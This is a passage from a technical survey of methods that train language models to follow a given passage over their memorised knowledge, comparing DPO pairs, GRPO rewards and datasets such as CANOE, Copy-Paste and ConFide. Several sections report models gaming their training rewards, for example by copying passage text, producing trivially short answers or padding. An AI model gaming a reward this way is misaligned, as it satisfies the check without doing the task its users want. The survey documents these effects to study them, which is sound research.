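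The same gap appears in short answers. Zahraei and colleagues asked models for a one-sentence answer based on each document, rather than a summary of it. Averaged over 19 open models, the FaithGap was 30.6 points on safety topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on matters of opinion. Tests such as ConFiQA, which change facts like a country's capital or a person's employer, would miss most of this problem.

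To find out how much of the gap comes from safety data, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Tulu 3 data with and without the safety examples. Removing them improved faithfulness after DPO by 7.5 points on safety topics and slightly worsened it on facts and mathematics. The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety data explain little of it. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap on facts and mathematics to the model's reliance on its own knowledge, the problem that Context-DPO addresses.

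They suggest that DPO teaches the override because its pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as rejected. Their check of the Tulu 3 reward model supports a weaker version of this. It preferred the faithful response in most pairs, but less often on safety topics (78.6%), where the models were least faithful, than on matters of opinion (97.4%).

Changing the preference pairs had a much larger effect than removing the safety data. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary of an unacceptable document was the chosen completion, then repeated only the DPO stage. The FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, close to the 9.7 points that SFT alone had produced in their controlled run. This suggests that the new pairs prevented most of the harm from DPO but did not undo what the model had learned earlier.

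## Reinforcement learning on short answers that can be checked

A preference pair penalises only the mistake that someone put in it. Context-DPO's pair about Bobby Moore, for example, rejects the answer "Charles III" but not "Joe Biden", which is also wrong. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model makes its own mistakes during training. The researchers know that the passage's answer is "Željko Komšić", so a program can compare any answer the model writes with that name and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

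The known answer therefore replaces the pair of completions, and nobody has to train a reward model on human preferences. A rule can also reward a model for declining to answer when the passage is insufficient, as Zhang and colleagues do. The approach depends on short answers, though, because a program can't check a summary by comparing it with one expected text.

### Learning from a group of answers

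The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's critic. If a rule also replaces the reward model, only the model being trained and the reference model remain of PPO's four networks.

For a prompt x, the model writes G answers, o_1 to o_G, and the rule gives each a reward r_i. The advantage of an answer is

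A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then adjusts the weights to maximise

(1/G) Σ min( w_i · A_i, clip(w_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here w_i is π(o_i|x) / π_old(o_i|x), where π_old is the version of the model that generated the answers. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit until the model samples new answers. As in RLHF, the KL term keeps the model close to the reference model.

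Suppose that a passage says the United States fought Taiwan, and a model's four answers are "Taiwan", "Germany", "Germany" and "Austria". Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so "Taiwan" has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes "Taiwan" more likely and the other answers less likely, including "Austria", which nobody had to identify as a wrong answer in advance. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate depends on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and the advantages become 1.5 and −0.5.

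If all four answers are "Germany", every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all four answers are "Taiwan". *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups. *DAPO* (2025) discards them and keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both right and wrong answers.

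Silent groups are a particular problem with stubborn answers. If a model gives the passage's answer 0.25% of the time, the chance that it appears at least once is about 1% in four samples and 2% in eight. Discarding silent groups saves computation but doesn't teach the model anything about such questions. A preference pair contains the faithful answer even if the model would almost never write it, so the model can learn from the same question immediately under DPO. GRPO is better suited to questions that the model sometimes gets right.

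### CANOE's training data and rewards

CANOE, the reinforcement learning method of Si and colleagues, uses GRPO on the 10,000 synthetic questions that they also used for supervised fine-tuning. The questions come with four types of context.

| Type of context | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | A passage that states the answer |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | A passage with a chain of two to four facts |
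| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Up to three passages made for different questions, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Any of the above, with a false answer |

Despite its name, the inconsistent type mainly tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant text, since its passages don't have to contradict each other. The expected answer is true in the first three types, so a model can sometimes get the reward by answering from memory, but in the counterfactual type a remembered answer gets no reward.

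For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and then a short answer of a few words. Si and colleagues give "Super Mario originated from Japan" as an example of a long answer and "Japan" as the short one. The model can earn three rewards, each worth 1, and GRPO uses their sum.

- The accuracy reward requires the short answer to match the expected one exactly.
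- The proxy reward requires the long answer to lead to the right short answer.
- The format reward requires the model to mark the three parts correctly.

To compute the proxy reward, the training program replaces the passage in the prompt with the long answer and asks the model the same question again. If the model gives the expected short answer, the long answer gets a reward of 1. The table shows this for some invented long answers about the Taiwan passage.

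| Long answer | Likely short answer | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| The United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. | Taiwan | 1 |
| The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. | Germany | 0 |
| The United States entered the war in April 1917. | Germany, from memory | 0 |
| The United States declared war on Taiwan, which had sunk the *Lusitania*. | Taiwan | 1 |

The vague answer in the third row fails only because the passage is false. If the passage had said Germany, the model could have supplied the missing name from memory and earned the reward. The answer in the last row earns the reward despite including a detail that isn't in the passage, because the proxy reward checks only one fact. A long answer that copied the whole passage would probably earn it too. Si and colleagues added a reward for length to prevent such copying, but it made no significant difference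 to performance.

By the end of training, Llama-3-8B earned the format reward 99.4% of the time, the accuracy reward 70.3% and the proxy reward 66.1%. Using several rewards makes groups with no training signal less common, since answers that all earn the accuracy reward may still differ on the proxy reward.

### CANOE's results

Si and colleagues tested CANOE on the same datasets as Context-DPO and SCOPE. The table gives accuracy for the first five rows and FaithScore for the last three, before and after training.

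| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 → 80.9 | 61.0 → 75.2 |
| FiQA | 59.3 → 84.9 | 68.4 → 83.5 |
| CNQ | 45.2 → 73.4 | 68.2 → 76.4 |
| FaithEval | 52.0 → 74.6 | 56.1 → 70.5 |
| FollowRAG | 44.8 → 51.7 | 45.3 → 50.2 |
| XSum | 64.2 → 74.4 | 63.4 → 72.4 |
| WikiLarge | 77.1 → 84.4 | 57.8 → 86.1 |
| CLAPNQ | 58.5 → 64.9 | 61.2 → 65.2 |

Every score rose, including those on FaithEval and FollowRAG, where Context-DPO had lowered accuracy. On ConFiQA, Llama gained most on the questions with several false facts (49.1% to 79.8%) and least on those about a single fact (69.7% to 82.7%). When given no passage, the trained models answered the FaithEval questions about as well as before, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged their knowledge.

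The paper's headline average uses exact match for short answers where it applies. Llama's average rose from 47.7% to 70.3% and Qwen's from 49.0% to 68.0%. FiQA accounts for 8.9 points of Llama's 22.6-point gain, because Llama's exact match on FiQA rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, much more than its accuracy did. With accuracy in place of exact match, Llama's average rose by 16.2 points, from 57.4% to 73.6%.

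Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, because the CANOE models reasoned before answering, while the untrained models were told to answer short questions in just a few words. Llama gained most on ConFiQA's longer chains, where one would also expect reasoning to help most. Si and colleagues don't report how the untrained models score with CANOE's prompt.

#### Similarity to ConFiQA

CANOE's training data closely resemble ConFiQA, with the same relations and the same way of choosing entities. Si and colleagues collected 30,762 facts, slightly more than ConFiQA has, so the two presumably share most of their facts. They do not mention removing ConFiQA's test questions or facts from the training data. The passages differ in wording, but ConFiQA and FiQA are still weak tests of how well the method generalises.

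CNQ, FaithEval and FollowRAG provide better evidence because their questions come from elsewhere. Llama gained 28.2, 22.6 and 6.9 points on them, respectively. It also improved on Chinese documents, although its training data were in English. GPT-4o scored Llama's answers on DuReader, a set of questions about several documents, and the score rose from 65.2 to 75.3.

The comparison with other methods is less fair, because the Context-DPO and SCOPE models learned from different data than CANOE. CANOE also differs from Context-DPO in its training algorithm and its use of reasoning, and we can't tell from the results which of these caused the difference in performance. A fairer test would train the DPO model on preference pairs made from CANOE's own questions and let both models reason.

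### When the model learns to copy

Si and colleagues also trained Llama with parts of the method removed. The table shows averages over the short and long tasks. GPT-4o rated the quality of the long answers by how readable and coherent they were.

| Version | Short answers, accuracy | Short answers, exact match | Long answers, FaithScore | Long answers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.9 | 36.3 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
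| Full CANOE | 73.1 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 66.6 | 60.5 | – | 23.5 |
| No reasoning-required contexts | 69.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| No inconsistent contexts | 70.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| No counterfactual contexts | 67.8 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.7 |

Plain GRPO, which trained the model only on short answers, improved short answers considerably but ruined long ones, because the model copied phrases from the passage whatever the task. Asked for the type and definition of a dance, it wrote only "Ballet". Such replies pass the FaithScore check, so Si and colleagues left that score out.

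The prompt may have contributed as well as the reward. Plain GRPO's prompt asked for reasoning followed by "a concise response", while CANOE's asked for a detailed answer as well as a short one. If the tests used the same prompt as training, it would have encouraged plain GRPO's model to be brief. Training a model with CANOE's prompt but without the proxy reward would show how much that reward contributes.

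More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that when Si and colleagues replaced all 5,000 counterfactual items with true ones, accuracy on short answers still rose by 15.9 points, three quarters of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require training on false passages. It may come from reasoning before answering, or from learning to find the relevant fact in a passage. The average also includes FiQA and FollowRAG, which don't contain passages edited to contradict the model's memory.

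Rewarding long answers directly can lead to copying too. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, using as the reward the share of its sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. A copied sentence almost always passes, so the model copied more. The share of its words copied verbatim from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match on ASQA questions fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A KL penalty stopped the rise in copying, but refusals more than doubled, to 14.7%.

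Pham and colleagues got better results by scoring each sentence separately and giving credit only to sentences that the model had written itself, that the passages supported, and that said more than the question did. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%.

### Rewards for using the evidence

CANOE uses false passages so that the model gets no reward for answering from memory. Three methods from 2026 leave the passages unedited and instead reward the model for using them.

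#### CTRL-RAG

Context-aware decoding compares a model's probabilities with and without the passage. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, turn a similar comparison into a reward for training. Their questions come with several documents and labels for those that support the answer. For an answer y, they compute

E(y) = log P(y | question, all documents) − log P(y | question, all documents except d\*)

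where d\* is the supporting document whose removal makes the answer least likely. The contrastive likelihood reward is E(y) / √T if E(y) exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise, where T is the number of tokens in the answer.

If a nine-token answer has a log-probability of −3 with all the documents and −9 without the key document, E(y) is 6 and the reward is 6 / √9 = 2. If the model can produce the answer from memory, the log-probability might fall only to −3.5, and with a threshold of 1 the reward would be zero. Dividing by √T discourages padding. Without a length correction, the model produced repetitive text up to the maximum length, while dividing by T instead kept its answers from growing at all.

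A high reward shows only that the answer depends on the document, so Tan and colleagues rescaled it to between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by an accuracy reward, so that wrong answers get zero reward. They trained two Qwen3 models on multi-step questions, starting with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy with reasoning switched on, averaged over seven datasets and separately for PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that the models can't answer from memory.

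| Reward | 8B, average | 8B, PRGB | 30B, average | 30B, PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| Accuracy | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Contrastive likelihood | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Both | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The combined reward beat accuracy alone by 1.4 and 1.8 points on average, and by about 3 points on PRGB. With reasoning switched off, the average lead was just over 3 points for both models. Tan and colleagues report that the contrastive reward improved PRGB scores by more than three points in every comparison, but the contrastive reward alone gained between 0 and 3.6 points over the accuracy reward.

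#### EvidenceRL

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model's reasoning if the evidence supports it. A separate model scores each piece of evidence by the probability that it entails the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. The score furthest from zero determines the grounding reward, which counts twice as much as the rewards for correctness and format.

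Their closest test to short-form question answering is a set of 173 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error of about 9 points. But the share of its correct answers that the evidence supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. The same checking model supplied both the reward and the score, so some of this gain could come from Llama learning what that model accepts. In a retest with a different checker, the share still rose for all five models, by 1.0 to 15.5 points.

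Tamo and colleagues also compared their method, EvidenceRL, with DPO on diagnosing heart patients. For the DPO pairs, they ranked answers by grounding alone. EvidenceRL gave more accurate diagnoses for all five models, as one would expect, since only EvidenceRL rewards correct answers. Its average grounding was higher for both Llama models, but DPO's was clearly higher for two of the three Gemma models (68.9 against 54.0, and 62.5 against 46.2).

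#### LongRLVR

A model may need several passages from a long document to answer one question. Suppose an answer requires three passages and the model picks each independently with a probability of 10%. When it picks the first, it also picks the other two only 1% of the time, so picking the first rarely leads to a reward. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) prove in *LongRLVR* that this makes the learning signal for finding evidence very weak when the reward depends only on the final answer.

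Their remedy is to have the model list the numbered parts of the document it needs before it answers. A score F, between 0 and 1, measures how well the list matches the correct one, with more weight on finding every necessary part than on leaving out unnecessary ones. The total reward is

r + 0.1 · F + 0.9 · r · F

where r is the reward for the answer. If F is 0.8, a right answer earns 1.8 and a wrong one 0.08. Even a group of entirely wrong answers can therefore provide a signal, if some lists are better than others.

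On RULER-QA, which asks questions about texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.2% before training, 73.2% after GRPO with only the answer reward, and 88.9% with LongRLVR. The paper reports the gain as 73.2% to 88.9%, but the gain over the model before this training is 13.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B did improve with the answer reward alone, from 62.8% to 67.8%, and reached 80.3% with LongRLVR. These scores show that the models became better at finding evidence in long texts, but not how they behave when that evidence contradicts knowledge stored in their weights.

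*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* found only small gains on knowledge conflicts from five GRPO recipes of its own. The paper doesn't extend this result to methods like CANOE, which use synthetic data and specially designed rewards.

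## Later ways of building the pairs, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can vary the passages, the chosen answers or the rejected ones without changing the DPO loss. Context-DPO took all its material from Wikidata triples and fixed sentences. Later teams edited passages from ordinary question-answering datasets, built chosen answers from copied text, and wrote rejected answers with a single wrong detail.

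### Edited passages from existing datasets

Faithfulness-QA, which Ju and colleagues released in April 2026, is the largest collection of edited passages. Their software builds it in four steps:

1. It collects 76,953 people, places, organisations, dates and similar entities from the passages in SQuAD, and sorts them into eight types.
2. For each question, it looks for an entity in the passage that matches the answer.
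3. It replaces every occurrence of that entity with a random one of the same type and roughly similar length.
4. It discards faulty results, such as passages in which the replacement already appeared before the edit.

The software successfully edited 99,094 (56.7%) of the 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA. In 64% of the failures, the answer didn't match any named entity, often because it was a descriptive phrase or a common noun. Most of the other failures had no passage or no suitable replacement. The data therefore cover questions that suit entity swapping and leave out those answered with an explanation.

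Ju and colleagues didn't train a model on Faithfulness-QA, so its value as training data is unknown. They propose using it for supervised fine-tuning or for training a model's attention. Each record contains both the original answer and the substitute, so making preference pairs from it would be easy. But they didn't check whether any model knows the original answers, and a model that doesn't know them has no conflict to learn from.

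The quality of the data is also uncertain. A sample of 200 items passed every automatic check, but the checks largely repeat the filters from step 4, and the sample came only from the SQuAD half. In one of the paper's three examples, from the TriviaQA half, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa. The faithful answer is recorded as "Sri Lanka", but the extract from the edited passage still names the Maldives, so a preference pair made from this record would reward the unfaithful answer.

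### Chosen answers made of copied text

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the chosen completions. They began with RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the unsupported words in six models' answers to 839 questions. The models that copied more from the passages had fewer unsupported words. Long and colleagues took this as a reason to train models to copy, although six models are a small sample and differ in many ways besides copying.

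Copy coverage and copy density measure how much an answer copies from the passage. Coverage is the share of the answer's words that belong to copied stretches. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those stretches, divided by the length of the answer, so longer stretches raise it more. If eight words of a ten-word answer are copied, the coverage is 0.8. The density is 6.4 if the eight words form one stretch, but 0.8 if each is a separate stretch.

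Three prompting methods produce answers with a lot of copying:

- CP-Order has a model extract the relevant sentences word for word and then arrange them in a sensible order.
- CP-Link also has the model write short transitions, of at most 15 words, between the extracts.
- CP-Refine has a model write an answer and revise it, for up to five rounds, using a reviewer model's comments on copying, relevance and fluency.

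CP-Refine is the least rigid of the three, but its target is still strict. The copying score is 0.6 times the coverage plus up to 0.4 for density. To reach the target of 0.99, more than 98% of the words must come from the passage.

#### From copied answers to pairs

DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) generated six answers to each training question. Three came from the copying methods, one from the attributed prompt of Zhou and colleagues, one from a prompt for answers with citations, and one from the question alone. Automatic measures removed answers that were unfaithful, irrelevant or clumsy. A judge model then compared the remaining answers in pairs, checking for distorted facts and invented connections.

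The researchers added the final answer that the passage supports to the best copying answer and used the result as the chosen completion. They added wrong final answers to the other copying answers and used these, along with the unchanged ordinary answers, as rejected completions.

When the rejected completion copies from the text but ends wrongly, the model learns to draw the right conclusion from the quoted text. When the rejected completion is an ordinary answer, the model learns to prefer quoting to paraphrasing, and perhaps also to prefer answers that end with an explicit conclusion.

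Long and colleagues trained on about 1,800 pairs, roughly a tenth as many as the 18,000 that Context-DPO uses. They describe their data as a fiftieth of Context-DPO's, but that ratio compares the number of questions. They built about five pairs from each of 365 questions, while Context-DPO has one pair per question.

#### Results on FaithEval and ConFiQA

The paper reports improvements of "12.2% to 24.5%" on FaithEval over the best competing method. These are percentage points of multiple-choice accuracy, and the competing method isn't always the same.

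| Model | Copy-Paste | Best competing method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8 | 80.2 (Context-DPO) | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 89.3 | 77.1 (Context-DPO) | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 68.1 (CoCoLex) | 24.5 |

CoCoLex makes a model copy from the passage during decoding and involves no training. Long and colleagues didn't test any other trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the gain over another training method is about 12 points, not 24.5.

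Even that comparison gives Copy-Paste an advantage, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues tested on the other 759 FaithEval questions, which the model hadn't seen but which were similar to those it had trained on. Context-DPO had the advantage on ConFiQA, because it had trained on the test questions themselves. The table shows results on both benchmarks for Llama-3-8B, with ConFiQA averaged over its three sets. In the free-answer test, a response counts if it contains the passage's answer.

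| Method | FaithEval, multiple choice | FaithEval, free answer | ConFiQA, multiple choice | ConFiQA, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed prompt | 67.1 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| CoCoLex | 69.2 | 17.9 | 46.2 | 22.6 |
| CANOE | 71.4 | 34.0 | 65.1 | 83.6 |
| Context-DPO | 80.2 | 36.7 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| Copy-Paste | 92.8 | 37.2 | 83.8 | 85.3 |

Copy-Paste leads Context-DPO on FaithEval by 12.6 points when the model chooses from several options, but by 0.5 when it answers freely. This may be because FaithEval's expected answers are long phrases, which a model can easily word differently. Copy-Paste's lead over CANOE on ConFiQA also shrinks, from 19 points to 2. Copy-Paste therefore seems to help most when the model has to choose from several options.

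The best evidence that Copy-Paste's training generalises comes from Mistral-7B, where it averaged 82.6% on ConFiQA's multiple-choice questions without training on any of them. Context-DPO, which trained on all of them, averaged 82.2%. Copy-Paste also improved accuracy on true passages, raising the average on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and ConFiQA's original passages from 90.3% to 95.7% across the three models.

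Si and colleagues found that Context-DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on FaithEval. But when Long and colleagues told the model to output only the letter of an option, Context-DPO scored 13 points higher on the benchmark than the untrained model with the attributed prompt. This suggests that much of the loss Si and colleagues found came from the form of the answers.

Long and colleagues also tested what each part of the data contributes, using Llama-3.1-8B on ConFiQA. Pairs made only from ordinary answers worked less well than the full set. Leaving out the final answers lowered accuracy more, often almost to that of the untrained model. The pairs therefore had to show which conclusion to draw from the copied text, as well as the text itself.

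### Copying and faithfulness

An answer can use only the passage's words and still be unfaithful. If the passage says that Anna beat Maria, "Maria beat Anna" uses the same words but reverses the result. Quoting whole sentences prevents this error but allows others. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) reports a human evaluation of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that only extract text. It identifies five kinds of problem, including pronouns that refer to the wrong person and sentences that mislead without their surroundings. CP-Order can have both of these problems because it takes sentences out of context and rearranges them.

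Copying can also produce an answer that is faithful but useless. CoCoLex had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.84 and 10 for Copy-Paste. But only 17.9% of CoCoLex's free answers on FaithEval contained the expected answer. Long and colleagues call this "blind copying". Pham and colleagues saw a similar result when they rewarded a model for supported sentences.

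Copying works best when a sentence in the passage states the answer. On PubMedQA questions where the original annotators readily agreed, Copy-Paste raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the annotators had to negotiate an answer, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. A passage may support an answer that no single sentence states, and quoting the passage does not supply the reasoning needed to reach that answer.

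The amount of copying is an almost meaningless measure of faithfulness when answers are only a few words long, because a model can copy the wrong name from the passage. The model trained with ParamMute typically replied in four tokens, with a coverage of 1.0, but it gave the expected answer less often than Copy-Paste did.

### Rejected answers with one altered fact

Chen and colleagues designed ConFide to teach this distinction. Its rejected answers are fluent and mostly accurate, but each contains a small error that the passage contradicts.

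The data come from two collections of documents with responses that carry a label for faithfulness. The software breaks each response into atomic facts, which are single claims with a subject, a relation and an object. It then alters a fact in one of three ways and rewrites the response around the altered fact:

- An entity swap replaces the object with another name from the same document.
- A numerical distortion changes a number by a plausible amount.
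- A relation inversion reverses the claim.

In one example, a news report says that the footballer Yoshinori Muto graduated from Keio University and will join the Dutch club Vitesse Arnhem on loan. The rejected answer has him completing "his economics degree at Vitesse Arnhem". In another, the report says that Chelsea's interest in Muto has nothing to do with a sponsorship deal, but the rejected answer calls the move a direct result of the deal.

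The chosen answer is a paraphrase of the original response if that response was faithful, and otherwise a version that GPT-4o has corrected against the document. Paraphrasing varies the wording, so the model can't learn to recognise good answers by a fixed template, as it might with Context-DPO.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on ConFiQA, in addition to the DPO and SFT versions compared earlier. They plot the scores on the 200 test questions but don't give the numbers, so only their order is clear.

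| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| ConFide with DPO | Best on all four measures (P_c, exact match, P_o and M_R) |
| ConFiQA with DPO | Behind ConFide with DPO on all four |
| ConFide with SFT | Still relied heavily on memory |

The two ConFide models were trained on the same dataset, so comparing them is fairer than comparing ConFide with ConFiQA. The test questions came from LLM-AggreFact, which also supplied two thirds of ConFide's training examples, while the model trained on ConFiQA was tested on unfamiliar documents. With only 200 questions, each score also has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

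Surprisingly, ConFide reduces reliance on memory even though its documents are unedited and its rejected answers aren't what a model would remember. A model could reject a degree from Vitesse Arnhem without reading the report, because football clubs don't award degrees.

### One question, two constructions

SQuAD includes a question about who allegedly saw the Virgin Mary at Lourdes in 1858. The answer in the passage is Saint Bernadette Soubirous, which Faithfulness-QA changes to Kiyomori. The table shows how Copy-Paste could use the edited passage and how ConFide could use the original. The completions in the table are invented, but they follow each method's rules.

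| | Copy-Paste | ConFide |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | "... the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Kiyomori in 1858." | "... the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858." |
| Chosen | The Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Kiyomori in 1858. Answer: Kiyomori. | Mary is said to have appeared to Bernadette Soubirous in 1858. |
| Rejected, conclusion or fact altered | The Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Kiyomori in 1858. Answer: Saint Bernadette Soubirous. | Mary is said to have appeared to Bernadette Soubirous in 1868. |
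| Rejected, another version | Bernadette Soubirous, a miller's daughter, reported the apparitions. | Mary is said never to have appeared to Bernadette Soubirous. |

A model that has memorised the story of Lourdes has to override that memory to prefer the Copy-Paste answer. It can rank both ConFide pairs correctly from memory, so training on them could even make it rely more on memory. This risk is lower with obscure documents, such as a report about Muto's loan, because the model has probably memorised nothing relevant.

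In the Copy-Paste pair in the third row, both responses contain the same quotation, so it cancels out, as the shared text does in Context-DPO's one-entity pairs. Only the pair in the fourth row trains the model to prefer quoting.

### Where rejected answers come from

Templates and edited facts make the error easy to control, but the model may rarely make that error itself. Other methods take rejected answers from a model:

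- **The model's own errors.** *Hit-RAG* (2026) pairs successful generations with failed ones, including some in which the model wrongly trusted a passage.
- **A weaker model.** *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains models to extract matching and conflicting statements from pairs of narratives, and takes rejected answers from the small LLaMA-3.2-1B.
- **Noisy decoding.** SCOPE, the method of Duong and colleagues, mixes in words from a model that can't see the document.

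A rejected answer from another model may differ from the chosen one in length and style as well as accuracy, and the model being trained may learn the style instead of the accuracy. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* limits this by excluding rejected answers of a very different size and by mostly replacing items rather than adding or removing them. If the weaker model gives no suitable answer, the method makes a small change to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models learned to recognise the dataset when examples of answering and of declining to answer came from different datasets.

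#### A comparison from 2024

Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the broadest comparison of these sources in *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*. They trained a reward model on preference pairs and used it with PPO to train Mistral-7B, so their evidence about DPO is indirect.

The basic pairs came from entailment datasets, in which people had labelled whether a text supports a claim. Supported claims became chosen answers and unsupported claims became rejected ones. These pairs were combined with one of three kinds of synthetic pair. In the first kind, the rejected answer came from a weaker model, for example Falcon-40B rather than Falcon-180B. In the second, questions about the same document were swapped, so that the rejected answer was accurate but addressed the wrong question. The third used answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random,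 and kept those that automatic checkers flagged as unfaithful.

GPT-4 judged the resulting models' answers to 300 questions by correctness and helpfulness. It preferred the model trained with weaker-model pairs in 62% of comparisons and the one trained on entailment data alone in 23%. Three automatic measures of faithfulness instead gave higher scores to the model trained on entailment data alone.

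| Training data for the reward model | ANLI | FactCC | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral-7B) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Entailment only | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entailment and weaker-model answers | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Entailment and swapped questions | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Entailment and filtered random answers | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Copying probably explains part of the disagreement, since automatic checkers give it higher scores. The entailment-only model scored 0.75 on a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches the document, while the weaker-model version scored 0.27. When Naseem and colleagues used an automatic checker as the reward, the resulting model answered a question about how the sperm whale got its name with facts about the animal's size.

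A stronger model's answer is usually better than a weaker model's in several ways at once, so training on pairs of the two improves general quality more than faithfulness. Naseem and colleagues suggest something similar, since adding these pairs made the reward model slightly worse at detecting unfaithful text.

Duong and colleagues considered using a model's own unfaithful summaries as rejected completions, but decided against it because software can't reliably detect them. Short answers avoid much of this difficulty. When the answer is a single name, string matching can detect errors, so a program could build a separate set of pairs for each model from its own mistakes.

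## What the training changes inside the model

Training on preference pairs slightly changes a very large number of weights, and we can't tell from a higher score what those changes did. The model may have learned a new way of using passages, or it may now rely more on one it already had. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, by Prakhar Gupta and Vaibhav Gupta, is the most direct attempt to find out which. They located the parts of one model that matter for following a passage, trained the model in nine ways, and then looked for the same parts in the trained versions.

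### Nine recipes from one model

Gupta and Gupta started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They asked it to complete 4,000 facts from memory, taken from CounterFact, a collection of facts with false alternatives, and kept the 1,089 it got right. They then put a false version of each fact before the same unfinished sentence, as in "The capital of Hungary is Vienna. The capital of Hungary is", and recorded how the model finished it. The starting model's update rate was 55.8%. The table shows how many percentage points each recipe added to this rate in one run and, for some recipes, the average over four runs with different random seeds.

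| Method | What the training rewards or imitates | One run | Four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Word overlap with the correct answer | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | The same, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| GRPO | Word overlap, plus correct citations | 0.4 | – |
| GRPO | Word overlap, plus answers that the passage makes more likely | 1.8 | – |
| GRPO | The false answer in an edited passage | 0.8 | – |
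| SFT | Ordinary questions without conflicts | 2.5 | – |
| SFT | A mixture modelled on KAFT | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| SFT | 78% conflicts, 22% ordinary questions | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| DPO | Preference pairs from ConFiQA | 8.7 | 9.2 |

DPO did best, but it beat SFT on conflicts by only about three points. The recipes differ in data and training length as well as loss, so the table can't show how much of that lead comes from the rejected answers.

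DPO's gains were much larger on ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs. Five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families started with update rates between 36.2% and 58.6% and finished between 94.2% and 98.0%. The 1.5B model gained 38 points, four times its gain on CounterFact. SFT may come close to DPO even on ConFiQA. The 1.5B model trained on the KAFT mixture reached 90.4%, but that figure comes from only 52 answers and has a margin of error of about 8 points.

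These update rates also leave out answers that match neither or both of the expected ones. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged a sample of the ConFiQA answers, the share that followed the passage rose from 46% before DPO to 70% after it. On CounterFact, it rose from 45% to 61%. The judge and the string matching agreed only moderately (kappa 0.507, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the researchers labelled 100 answers, mostly ones on which the two methods disagreed, without seeing either verdict. These labels agreed with the judge much more often than with the string matching. The finding that DPO makes the model follow the passage more often therefore looks secure, but the size of the increase depends on the scoring method.

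DPO lowered some models' scores on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, F1 stayed at 44% for the 1.5B model but fell from 56.6% to 53.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and by 9.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B.
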